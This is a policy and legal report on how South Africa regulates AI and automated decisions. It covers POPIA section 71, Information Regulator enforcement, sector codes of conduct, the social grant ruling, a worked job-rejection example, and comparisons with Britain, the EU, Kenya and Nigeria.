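A responsible party needs a lawful ground for using personal information, such as consent or a contract. It may use only what its purpose requires, must keep the information secure and may not store it for longer than necessary. The storage limit is hard for AI developers to meet. Tshepo Boikanyo, the Regulator's executive for POPIA, told Mzekandaba that AI models often retain personal information beyond its intended purpose. Deleting a CV from a database is easy, but removing what a model learned from it may require retraining the model.

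A dispute over school results could narrow the Act's reach. The High Court set aside an enforcement notice about the publication of matric results and held that an examination number does not automatically make a result personal information, as Michalsons explained. Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, one of the Regulator's first members, thinks the judges may have been wrong and expects the Supreme Court of Appeal to consider the question (Mzekandaba, 2026, *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*). If the ruling stands, AI developers could more easily argue that POPIA does not cover datasets that use numbers in place of names.

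### Section 71 step by step

Section 71 restricts a decision only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It has legal consequences for the person or affects them "to a substantial degree". A refused loan probably qualifies, but the choice of which advert to show someone probably does not.
- It is based "solely" on automated processing of personal information.
- The processing is meant to produce a profile of the person, for example of their work performance, creditworthiness, reliability, health or conduct.

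The section does not mention AI. It can cover a simple scoring formula but may not cover an advanced model that only advises a human decision-maker. The Act does not define "solely", so a company could have an employee approve each result within seconds and argue that a human made the decision. A court might well reject that argument, but no South African court appears to have considered it.

#### The exceptions

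An organisation may still make such a decision in three situations:

- The decision concerns the conclusion or performance of a contract, and the person got what they asked for, such as a loan.
- The decision concerns a contract, and the organisation has taken "appropriate measures" to protect the person's legitimate interests.
- A law or a POPIA code of conduct governs the decision and specifies such measures.

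Consent is not on this list, so a ticked box on an application form does not make a fully automated refusal lawful. But the Act allows consent as a defence when someone sues for damages, so ticking the box could still weaken a later claim.

#### Representations and the logic of the decision

An organisation that relies on "appropriate measures" under the contract exception must let the person make representations about the decision and give them enough information about the "underlying logic" to do so. A bank that said only "our system declined your application" would not meet this requirement. If the bank said that an unpaid account had counted heavily against the applicant, the applicant could reply that they had settled it.

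The section does not require a human to reconsider the decision, and it sets no deadline for a reply. It also does not expressly require organisations to tell people that software made the decision, and people who do not know this are unlikely to object.

POPIA also does not grant an explicit right to an explanation, as the journal article *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* notes. A company could therefore try to describe its model only in general terms, without giving the reasons for a particular result. But the Act requires the company to give the person enough information to make representations, and a general description rarely tells people what to dispute.

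### Penalties and the Regulator's powers

News reports often mention POPIA's maximum penalties, a R10 million administrative fine and ten years in prison. A breach of section 71 is not in itself an offence, though, and an organisation risks those penalties only if it then defies the Regulator. A case would normally go through these steps:

1. Someone complains to the Regulator in writing. Anyone may do this, even if the decision did not affect them.
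2. The Regulator tries to settle the matter, investigates it or decides to take no action. In an investigation, it can summon witnesses, demand records and search premises with a warrant.
3. The Regulator's Enforcement Committee considers the case and recommends what to do.
4. The Regulator issues an enforcement notice, which can order the organisation to change how it processes information or to stop.
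5. The organisation complies or appeals to the High Court within 30 days. It does not usually have to comply while an appeal is under way.
6. If the organisation ignores the notice, it commits an offence. The Regulator can then fine it, or a court can impose a fine, a prison sentence or both.

The state keeps the fine, so a person who wants compensation has to sue under section 99 or ask the Regulator to sue for them. They do not need to prove intent or negligence, but the organisation can defend itself by showing that compliance was not reasonably practicable.

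The Regulator can also assess an organisation without a complaint. After one such assessment, it fined First National Bank (FNB) R1 million in October 2026 because the bank's app had exposed the information of 88 home loan applicants, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation*. Serious mishandling of account numbers is itself an offence, so the Regulator could fine FNB without waiting for it to ignore a notice. A company that broke section 71 would get a chance to comply first.

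Tlakula considers this grace period a weakness of the Act. She said public bodies tend to comply within the period the Regulator sets, so it cannot fine them (Mzekandaba, 2026, *POPIA grace period limits regulator’s fines*). People affected by a breach may care more about the correction than the fine, but the grace period gives organisations less reason to comply before someone complains.

By September, the justice and basic education departments had not paid the Regulator's largest fines, R5 million each. The Electoral Commission and Lancet Laboratories each paid R100,000. In April the Information Regulator (2026) said it had gone to court because Blouberg Local Municipality had ignored an enforcement notice, and the court halved the municipality's R500,000 fine. Mzekandaba does not link any of these fines to automated decisions.

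The Regulator has powers only over personal information. Snail ka Mtuze would prefer a separate AI institute that works with the Regulator on data, and does not want the Regulator to become the country's AI regulator as well.

### How a sector can make binding rules under POPIA

POPIA already lets sectors write codes of conduct that have legal force. An industry association or professional body can propose a code if it sufficiently represents its field. The Regulator publishes a notice in the Gazette, takes comments on the draft and must decide on the application within 13 weeks. It can also write a code itself after consulting the people affected.

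Sectors choose whether to apply for a code, and the Information Regulator (2022) described codes as "voluntary accountability tools" when it issued the first two. A code normally takes effect 28 days after the Regulator announces it in the Gazette. Under section 62, it then binds every class of organisation it names. Breaking a code counts as breaking POPIA's own conditions and is enforced through the same process.

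Each code must cover all of POPIA's conditions for lawful processing, or set equivalent duties, and explain how they apply in the sector. It must also provide for review and an expiry date. It can set up a complaints procedure with an independent adjudicator, whose decisions people can challenge before the Regulator.

Sectors have good reasons to apply for a code. Some kinds of processing, including credit reporting, normally require the Regulator's permission in advance, but not in a sector with a code. A code can also permit fully automated decisions that section 71 would otherwise forbid, if it specifies safeguards. These need not be the same as the safeguards in the contract exception, so the Regulator would have to make sure that a sector's code did not contain weaker ones.

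Only two approved codes appear in the register on the Information Regulator's *Codes of conducts* page:

| Applicant | Whom it represents | In force since | Review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Bureau Association | 30 of 44 registered credit bureaus | 4 November 2022 | 4 November 2027 |
| Banking Association South Africa | 33 banks | 4 November 2022 | 4 November 2027 |

The banking code took about 15 months from the first public notice in June 2021 to approval. In 2023 the Regulator also gave notice of proposed codes for research and for residential communities, but neither appears in the register of approved codes.

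Under the July plan, a sector could make part of its AI strategy binding without a new Act by turning it into a code. A staffing association, for example, could propose a code requiring a recruiter to review every automated rejection. But a code can deal only with personal information, so it could not set safety standards for farm machinery or provide schools with computers.

### Equality, privacy and administrative action

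The Constitution protects equality in section 9 and privacy in section 14, but people usually have to rely on the Acts that put those rights into practice. In 2025 the North Gauteng High Court refused to let a plaintiff base a privacy claim directly on the Constitution instead of POPIA. The main equality laws are the Employment Equity Act of 1998 for work and the Promotion of Equality and Prevention of Unfair Discrimination Act of 2000 for most other situations. Both prohibit indirect discrimination, so a developer who removes race from a model can still break the law if the model uses home addresses in a way that unfairly disadvantages one racial group.

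Section 33 of the Constitution and the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act of 2000 require the state to act lawfully and reasonably and to follow a fair procedure. If an official decision harms a person's rights, that person can ask for written reasons and have a court review the decision. A department that used AI to refuse a permit would still have to give reasons, and saying only that the system rejected the application would very likely be inadequate.

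#### The social grant case

The court ruling closest to the subject concerns the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month to adults with very little income. The South African Social Security Agency accepted applications only online and checked them automatically against bank accounts and government databases. Under rules from April 2022, the bank check prevailed if it conflicted with the databases. Applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal, so someone who had received a one-off gift from a relative might fail the check and be unable to explain the payment.

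In January 2025, Judge Twala ruled in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) that the online-only requirement was unconstitutional. The judge also found the bank and database checks unlawful, according to *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), a statement by the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that brought the case. Fasken's *Breaking barriers* (2025) explained that rejected applicants must be able to present new evidence on appeal.

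The ruling is more accurately described as a case about automation than about AI, since a program can compare bank deposits with an income limit without using AI. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley discussed it as an AI case in *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). In a passage carried by Stuff, he noted that automated decisions are "not inherently unlawful".

The ruling gives little guidance on section 71. Its summary lists the rights to social assistance, dignity and equality, but not POPIA. The ruling also may not be final, because the government appealed. GroundUp reported that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. It appears not to have issued a decision by 6 December. At the hearing, the applicants cited a 33% error rate in the databases and said that 99% of appeals had failed, according to Daily Maverick.

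An appeal normally suspends a court order, so the agency could continue its checks while the appeal was pending. In September, *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa, 2026) argued that the system was still wrongly excluding people because no human reviewed how they actually earned a living.

Courts have had few chances to fill the gaps in POPIA. Polity's *Code red to code regulated* (2026) described judicial interpretation of the Act in 2025 as limited and named only two notable decisions, one about surveillance footage.

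### Consumer protection and other business laws

The Consumer Protection Act of 2008 prohibits misleading claims about products, including exaggerated claims about what an AI system can do. Its definition of goods includes software, and suppliers can be liable for injury or property damage from defective goods even if they were not negligent. This liability would help someone injured by a faulty AI-controlled machine more than someone wrongly assessed by a model. Consumers can complain to the National Consumer Commission.

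Michalsons lists further laws that apply to AI. Under the Electronic Communications and Transactions Act, a company can be bound by a contract made by its automated system, even if no employee checked it. The Cybercrimes Act covers AI in security-sensitive settings, and the Companies Act makes directors responsible for how they govern the use of AI.

### Example: software rejects a job applicant

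Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 applications for a job. Its software scores each CV and automatically emails a rejection to everyone below a certain score. A 52-year-old applicant with relevant experience is rejected four minutes after applying. Recruitment has no AI regulator or POPIA code of its own, so she has to rely on general law.

POPIA and the Employment Equity Act both apply. The Consumer Protection Act does not, because the job applicant is not the retailer's customer. The law on administrative action does not cover a private employer's hiring, and courts generally treat even the state's employment decisions as labour matters.

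| Claim | What she must show | Where she can go | What she could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of section 71 | Software alone profiled and rejected her, with a substantial effect on her | Information Regulator | An order to change or stop the process |
| Damages under POPIA | The same breach, and the loss or distress it caused | A civil court | Compensation |
| Unfair discrimination | Facts linking the rejection to her age or another protected ground | Commission for Conciliation, Mediation and Arbitration (CCMA), then usually the Labour Court | Compensation or an order to change the practice |

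#### The POPIA claim

A CV score that predicts work performance is a profile, and losing the chance of a job probably counts as a substantial effect. The retailer might rely on the contract exception, arguing that it screened applicants in order to conclude an employment contract. That exception would have required it to explain the logic behind the score and let the applicant respond. If the exception does not cover a rejection that leads to no contract, section 71 prohibits the decision. The retailer offered neither safeguard, so it would be in breach under both interpretations.

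She could start by asking the retailer in writing whether a person reviewed her application and how the software scored it. POPIA also gives her a right to request the personal information the retailer holds about her, which should include her score. The retailer may refuse to disclose trade secrets, and if it bought the software from a supplier, it may not know how the software works.

#### The discrimination claim

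The Employment Equity Act protects job applicants as well as employees. The grounds it lists include age, race, gender and disability. If an applicant alleges discrimination on a listed ground, the employer has to prove that it did not happen or was fair. The applicant still needs some facts to support the allegation, because suspicion alone is unlikely to be enough. If an applicant believes that hiring software penalised her for something not listed, such as a gap in her CV, she has to prove that the practice was irrational, discriminatory and unfair.

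Section 8 of the same Act may also help her. It prohibits psychological tests and "other similar assessments" unless they are scientifically valid, can be applied fairly and are not biased against any group. Software that infers personality from a video interview could well fall under this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a program that only searches CVs for qualifications.

She has six months to refer the dispute to the CCMA. An investigation by the Information Regulator could take longer, so she should not wait for its result.

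#### What remains hard to prove

The quick rejection suggests, but does not prove, that nobody read her application. The retailer could say that a manager had approved the cut-off score in advance or looked through the list of rejected names. Without a ruling on the meaning of "solely", she could not be sure that section 71 would still apply despite this human involvement.

Discrimination is even harder to show from a single result. If the software rejected 60% of applicants over 45 and 30% of younger ones, the difference would be strong evidence, but only the retailer and its supplier could calculate it, and they might never have done so. To recover lost wages, she would also have to show that she would probably have got the job, which is difficult when 1,000 people applied.

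The Regulator could obtain much of this evidence. Anyone can ask it to assess whether a system complies with POPIA, and it can require the retailer to supply information for that purpose. An assessment could establish whether anyone reviewed the rejections and what information the software used. The Regulator would not decide whether the retailer had discriminated under employment law, so she would still have to take that claim to the CCMA or the Labour Court.

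## Gaps and conflicts between sectors, and ways to deal with them

A sector-led policy relies on regulators that already know their industries and have legal powers. It works less well when a use of AI falls under no regulator or several, or when the responsible body lacks money, staff or authority. Britain has used a similar approach since 2023, and its parliamentary committees have found many of the problems that South African critics expect.

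### The case for leaving AI to sectors

The harm an AI system can do depends heavily on what people use it for. If a chatbot suggests the wrong word in an email, it wastes a few seconds, but the same error in a prescription could kill someone. A health regulator can judge that risk better than a general AI office because it knows how doctors prescribe and how often pharmacists catch their mistakes. TechCabal similarly argued that a mining regulator already understands the risks in mining, so government has little reason to build a new bureaucracy. Timcke, Schroeder and Haller also pointed out in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* that AI is a range of different models, which may need different kinds of regulation.

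Existing regulators can also act sooner than a new AI authority, which would first need an Act, and that can take years. Parliament passed POPIA in 2013, but the Information Regulator could not enforce most of it until July 2021. With the same delay, enforcement of an AI Act passed today would start in 2034.

The argument about cost is weaker, because the sector-led approach is clearly cheaper only if regulators do little about AI. The government would save the salaries and offices of the new bodies in the April draft, but each sector regulator would need its own staff who can test AI systems. If ten regulators each hired two engineers, they would employ twenty, compared with ten in a central team of that size.

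Sectors can also change their rules at different speeds. Banks may need detailed rules on credit models soon, while farmers may need none for years, and a regulator can usually revise guidance faster than Parliament can amend an Act. In July, Khusela Diko, who chairs Parliament's communications committee, called waiting for a perfect framework "a luxury that we do not have", according to Mzekandaba. She cited the government's long-delayed plan for set-top boxes (digital television decoders), where new technology arrived before officials had finished regulating the old.

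### Where the approach can fail

#### Uses that no sector covers

Recruitment software belongs to no single sector in South Africa or Britain. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, named recruitment, policing and government as areas with poor regulatory coverage, according to Tech Monitor.

Supporters of sector-led policy can reply that general laws still apply and that government can make an existing department responsible for a neglected use of AI. For example, South Africa's labour minister can issue codes of good practice under the Employment Equity Act, and anyone who applies the Act must take a relevant code into account. One code on hiring software could cover mines, shops and banks without an AI Act.

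That would work for recruitment because people already know about the gap. Someone also has to look for gaps nobody has noticed yet, but the July plan, as reported, does not assign that job to anyone.

#### Systems that several regulators claim

Suppose a medical scheme, South Africa's form of private health insurance, offers an app that assesses members' symptoms and decides whether the scheme will pay for a scan. The Council for Medical Schemes would want to know whether the scheme had paid what its rules require. SAHPRA could treat the software as a medical device, and the Information Regulator would have authority over the health data. The HPCSA could discipline a doctor who approved the app's decisions without checking them.

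These bodies could make conflicting demands. SAHPRA might want the scheme to keep detailed patient records for monitoring the app's accuracy, while the Information Regulator might want the scheme to delete them. *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation* (Olorunju, 2026) describes overlapping jurisdictions and "confusion over who authorises what" as causes of AI misuse.

Some overlap is useful, though, because each regulator in the example answers a different question, and a patient whose complaint fails with one can try another. The scheme mainly needs to know in advance which demand prevails when demands conflict. The regulators could settle that in a written agreement and name a lead regulator.

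#### General-purpose models used everywhere

A bank, a clinic and a school can all build services on the same large language model. If the developer changes the model in a way that causes a new kind of error, each sector's regulator may receive only a few complaints and miss the pattern. The institutions cannot repair the model themselves, and no South African sector regulator has clear authority over the developer.

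AI agents, which can answer questions and use other software to carry out tasks, make the boundaries between sectors harder to maintain. Within a minute, an agent could read a patient's email, book an appointment and pay for it, a task that involves communications, health and finance. Benjamin Rosman, who chairs the expert panel on the redraft, described the move towards agents to President Ramaphosa's delegation in California in November, according to SAnews' *SA urged to build capacity to harness AI opportunities* (2026).

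Regulators can still control how organisations in their sectors use a model, and this may be where South Africa has the most influence. Most leading developers are based abroad and could refuse to submit a model for testing, but a bank or hospital needs a local licence. If several regulators required the same contract terms, the institutions they regulate could also bargain with a developer together. This approach works well for banks but poorly for people who use a chatbot directly, because there is no licensed institution between them and the developer.

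#### Regulators without staff or money

TechCabal predicted that well-funded financial regulators might enforce rules strictly while other sectors fell behind, and that companies could learn to exploit the weaker ones. It also warned that an initial risk rating can go out of date. For example, a simple chatbot can end up making important decisions as its owner adds data and functions. A regulator without the staff to recheck it after approval would miss the change.

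A central regulator could use AI experts more efficiently, though it would not increase their number and would compete for them with banks, universities and the existing regulators. A small regulator may need a specialist for only a few weeks a year, so a shared technical team makes more sense than a permanent post in every sector.

#### Unequal protection for the same harm

When a lender refuses someone a loan, the National Credit Act entitles the applicant to the dominant reason if they ask for it. The Act gives no matching right to someone whose application to rent a flat is rejected by a letting agent's software, because that person did not apply for credit. Both applicants could have the same error in their credit records, and losing the flat may hurt more than being refused the loan.

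Different rules are sometimes fair. A hospital should have to test a diagnostic system more thoroughly than a shop tests a system that recommends products. POPIA's rule on automated decisions also gives everyone some protection, but only where software alone makes the decision. A national minimum standard would remove the difference between the borrower and the tenant, which is harder to defend because it depends on which industry made the decision and has little to do with the risk.

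#### Guidelines that nobody must follow

Olorunju argued in ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026) that self-regulating organisations may choose the ethical principles that suit what they already do. She concluded that government has to provide enforceable laws.

She also wrote in November that none of the existing sector efforts on responsible AI has the force of law. This is slightly too strong, since the rules on automated financial advice bind the companies that provide it. Guidelines can also gain some force indirectly. The HPCSA can use its guidelines in disciplinary cases, a court may consult accepted guidance when deciding whether a company was negligent, and the state could require its suppliers to follow the national guidelines. But a private school or a recruitment agency that does no business with the state could still ignore them.

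### Britain's experience since 2023

The British government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023. It decided against a new regulator and gave existing ones five principles to apply in their own fields:

- Safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably and resist attack.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI.
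- Fairness: systems should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
- Accountability and governance: someone should be clearly responsible for each system.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* lists the privacy, workplace safety, equality and competition regulators among those that were to write specific rules for their fields. South Africa's July plan is similar. The British principles were not law either, and regulators had no legal duty to apply them.

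Within months, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) warned that regulators' powers varied greatly and that many regulators would be unable to make companies follow all five principles. For instance, a regulator that cannot demand a company's records can do little about transparency.

#### What reviews have found

The UK's main regulators were confident at first, telling the House of Commons science committee in 2024 that they were "well-placed" to deal with AI in their sectors, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The committee was more cautious. It welcomed a government study of whether regulators needed new powers and wanted ministers to report to Parliament every quarter on how well the approach was working.

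By February 2026 British regulators were less optimistic. On 4 February the equality, privacy and communications regulators gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that they asked for more money and closer cooperation, and warned that new legal powers would not be enough. At least 13 British regulators had some responsibility for AI, but none was dedicated to it. Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords who wants an AI law for all sectors, wrote in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that all three regulators at the hearing had said technology was moving faster than traditional regulation.

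A use of AI can fall outside a regulator's powers even in a sector with well-established oversight, such as schools. A witness said in evidence published by the UK Parliament that Britain's education regulators have no explicit responsibility for technology in schools. South African schools have the same gap.

The problems extend to finance, the sector where this approach should work best. The House of Commons Treasury Committee found that the approach gives firms "little practical clarity" about how existing rules apply to AI, according to the law firm HFW. The committee thought the uncertainty could increase risks to consumers and asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance on its rules and senior managers' responsibility. British financial regulators had staff and powers that many other regulators lack, but had not explained their expectations clearly enough. South Africa's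 financial regulators could avoid this problem by issuing specific guidance when the consultation on their discussion paper ends.

The most thorough review is the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which appeared on 14 September after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The committee called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. It also objected that developers could pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations often have less money and are less able to find faults.

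Checks also came too late. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee said that most of the relevant laws apply only once an organisation puts a system into use. Regulators could not test systems before release or block dangerous ones. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but developers take part voluntarily.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, another House of Commons committee, looked at the most advanced models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. For example, the government has no statutory power to access or stop a model, and developers have no general duty to report serious incidents. Such gaps are hard for a sector-led system to close because they concern how companies build and release models, before any sector uses them.

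This evidence is limited because parliamentary inquiries attract people with complaints, and the committees could not compare Britain's record with what a central regulator would have achieved. But several committees with different interests found similar weaknesses over three years. Their findings make it hard to argue that principles and existing regulators are enough without extra money, coordination and some new powers.

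#### The British AI bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the UK government said it would seek to legislate on the developers of the most powerful AI models. By October 2026 it had not introduced a bill (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The human rights committee wanted a much broader law than the government had promised. The committee's version would sort systems by risk, ban some uses, require advance approval for others and create a regulator that could withdraw a system from the market.

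The British government had until mid-November to respond to the committee. At the end of that month, Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A bill therefore looks unlikely soon. South Africa could face the same delay if it starts with guidelines and leaves legislation until later.

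### The EU, Kenya and Nigeria

The European Union chose a single law. Its AI Act bans a few uses, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, and sets strict duties for high-risk ones. It also sets separate rules for general-purpose models, so their developers have obligations before a bank or hospital uses the models.

The duties start at different times. Those for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but EU lawmakers negotiated a postponement in 2026.

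| Part of the EU AI Act | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable uses | February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2028 |

A single law can close a legal gap long before its protections take effect. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but job applicants will have waited more than three years from then for its main protections against faulty hiring software.

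The EU also relies on sector regulators. Financial supervisors will usually check how banks comply with the AI Act, and medical devices will go through their existing approval system. The main difference from Britain is that EU regulators will apply a common set of binding rules. South Africa could combine national rules with sector enforcement in the same way.

TechCabal also describes the more centralised bills in Kenya and Nigeria. Nigeria's licensing proposal, the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, draws on the EU Act and focuses most on surveillance, finance and public administration. Kenya's 2026 AI bill, written with coming elections in mind, also sorts systems by risk. It would criminalise creating deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) of people without their consent, and would let start-ups test products under lighter supervision.

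The Kenyan and Nigerian proposals were still bills in April 2026, so there was no evidence from them on whether central regulation works better than sector-led regulation in an African country. They do illustrate different forms of central regulation. Kenya's criminal penalties would address a specific harm that crosses sectors, while Nigeria's licences would require a regulator with enough staff to examine applications.

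### Limits of the comparison

Britain put its approach into practice in 2023, and its regulators have had five agreed, though vague, principles. South Africa has not published its guidelines, and its sectors have only the 2024 framework, which Timcke and colleagues criticised for not assigning specific responsibilities or providing a way to coordinate sectors.

South Africa also starts with weaker regulators in some fields. SAHPRA had not begun registering medical devices by October 2025, while Britain has regulated them for decades. If British regulators still find AI difficult despite having more money and experience, South African ones will probably find it harder.

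The findings on advanced models are less relevant to South Africa. Britain has major AI laboratories, and its committees spent much of their effort on developers. South Africa mostly imports its models, so it could gain more at first from checking how institutions buy and use them.

South African courts can strike down an Act or a government decision that violates the Constitution's Bill of Rights, as the High Court did with the online-only system for social grants. British courts can review government decisions but cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. South Africans may therefore have a better chance than people in Britain of getting unfair uses of AI by the state corrected, if they can find a lawyer and wait for the result.

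The EU is an even less suitable model to copy in full. Its market is very large, so foreign developers have a strong reason to comply with its rules, but a developer might leave South Africa if complying cost more than the market was worth. Alex Sobel, who chairs the British human rights committee, said that no country's current AI regulation was fit for purpose.

### Four possible remedies

The options differ most in whether they need new legislation. A government could combine them, starting with the ones it can set up quickly.

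| Remedy | New Act needed? | Problems it would help with most |
|---|---|---|
| Forum of regulators | No | Overlapping claims and conflicting demands |
| Central body that fills gaps | Not for advice and coordination | Uncovered uses and shortages of experts |
| Legal duty on sectors to act | Yes, but it could be short | Missing strategies and ignored guidelines |
| AI Act | Yes | Unequal protection and general-purpose models |

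#### A forum of regulators

A forum lets regulators agree on common definitions, share information and decide who leads when a case involves several of them. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together four regulators, covering privacy, competition, finance and communications. The April draft proposed something similar, and Diko supports a forum of technology and media regulators.

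South African competition law already has a stronger way to manage overlaps between regulators. The Competition Act requires a sector regulator that shares jurisdiction with the Competition Commission to negotiate an agreement with it. AI regulators could sign such agreements voluntarily, and a later Act could make them compulsory.

But a forum's members can share only the powers they already have, so they cannot regulate a use of AI that none of them covers. The British forum had existed for years when the human rights committee found that nobody was coordinating AI regulation as a whole.

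#### A central body that fills gaps

A small national office could keep a public list of AI uses that no regulator covers and ask a department to take responsibility for each one. It could also lend technical staff to regulators and direct complaints to the right place. It would be much smaller than the Regulatory Authority in the April draft, because sector regulators would keep the power to inspect and fine.

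British proposals include versions of this idea. Tech Monitor reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted an AI ombudsman to help people affected by AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a single point of contact for concerns, but within a regulator with strong powers of its own.

The DCDT could set up an advisory office without waiting for Parliament, but the office could not compel anyone to cooperate. If the police or a provincial education department refused a request, the office would have to persuade a minister to intervene. An Act could give it limited powers, such as the right to demand information, without making it a general AI regulator.

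#### A legal duty on sectors to act

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended giving regulators a legal duty to "have regard to" Britain's AI principles and a common set of powers. Under such a duty, a regulator must seriously consider the principles but may depart from them for a good reason.

South Africa could make the duty more concrete with a short Act that names the body responsible for each sector strategy, sets a deadline and requires a yearly report to Parliament. The health department and SAHPRA could then no longer leave the task to each other. If a responsible body missed its deadline, an affected organisation could ask a court to order it to act.

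The duty would not guarantee a useful strategy, because a department with no AI staff could meet the deadline by copying another sector's document. Parliament would need to fund the work, and the Act would have to specify the minimum content of each strategy, such as how people can complain.

#### An AI Act

A full AI Act could set the same minimum rights in every sector, place duties on developers and ban some uses without replacing sector regulators. Rijo reported that the British human rights committee wanted broad principles in the law and the details in codes of practice, which regulators can update more easily.

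An Act would take the longest to prepare and would cost the most to enforce. If it defined high-risk AI too broadly, small companies could face heavy paperwork for fairly harmless systems. If Parliament passed it without funding a regulator, it would share the main weakness of voluntary guidelines.

Olorunju's research supports a gradual approach. According to ITWeb, she found no perfect model and advised countries to start with frameworks they can realistically carry out. For South Africa, a forum and a public list of gaps would be realistic first steps. The short Act would be the most valuable addition because it would make sector strategies compulsory without first creating a large new institution. Parliament could then use the strategies to decide which problems need a broader AI Act.

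### The proposal in Parliament and the debate over the redraft

TechCentral reported that MPs on the communications committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act at their November meeting with DCDT officials. The committee does not appear to have introduced a bill by 6 December.

Under section 73 of the Constitution, a committee of the National Assembly can introduce a bill itself without waiting for the DCDT to write one, although only the finance minister can introduce a bill that imposes a tax or levy. No party has a majority in the Assembly, so the bill would need support from several parties. The committee would also want the department's help, because officials and regulators would have to carry out the law.

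The proposal is compatible with Diko's view in July that existing institutions were sufficient, because an Act could give new duties to ICASA, the Information Regulator and other existing bodies without creating another one. An Act could also deal with the gap she described in how the law treats an AI system's reasoning. She told the July symposium that only 33 of 178 countries had passed AI legislation, most of them in the EU, and that South Africa should develop its own model.

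Critics want different things from the redraft. Olorunju wants binding rules based on the Constitution, clearer mandates and a multidisciplinary oversight body. She also wants to avoid duplicating institutions, so her proposal is closer to a small central body than to the seven bodies in the April draft. When ITWeb asked which constitutional institutions should have a role, she answered, "Honestly, all of them." Involving them all would bring in a lot of expertise but also make clear mandates more important.

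Other critics are more concerned with how the government makes the policy. Malisa-van der Walt (2026) argued in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa’s AI policy* that the redraft has to win back public trust after the withdrawal. Whitehead called for rules to be built in from the start. Sector-led policy makes this harder if companies buy and install AI systems years before their sector has a strategy.

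Those working on the redraft or supporting it also want more than light regulation. Cabinet, for example, called in June for national standards on ethical AI. Rosman said in November that South Africa needs institutions and policies to keep powerful systems under meaningful human oversight, SAnews reported. He also wants the country to invest in its own skills and choose carefully where it depends on foreign technology. He did not say whether the institutions should be new or existing ones.
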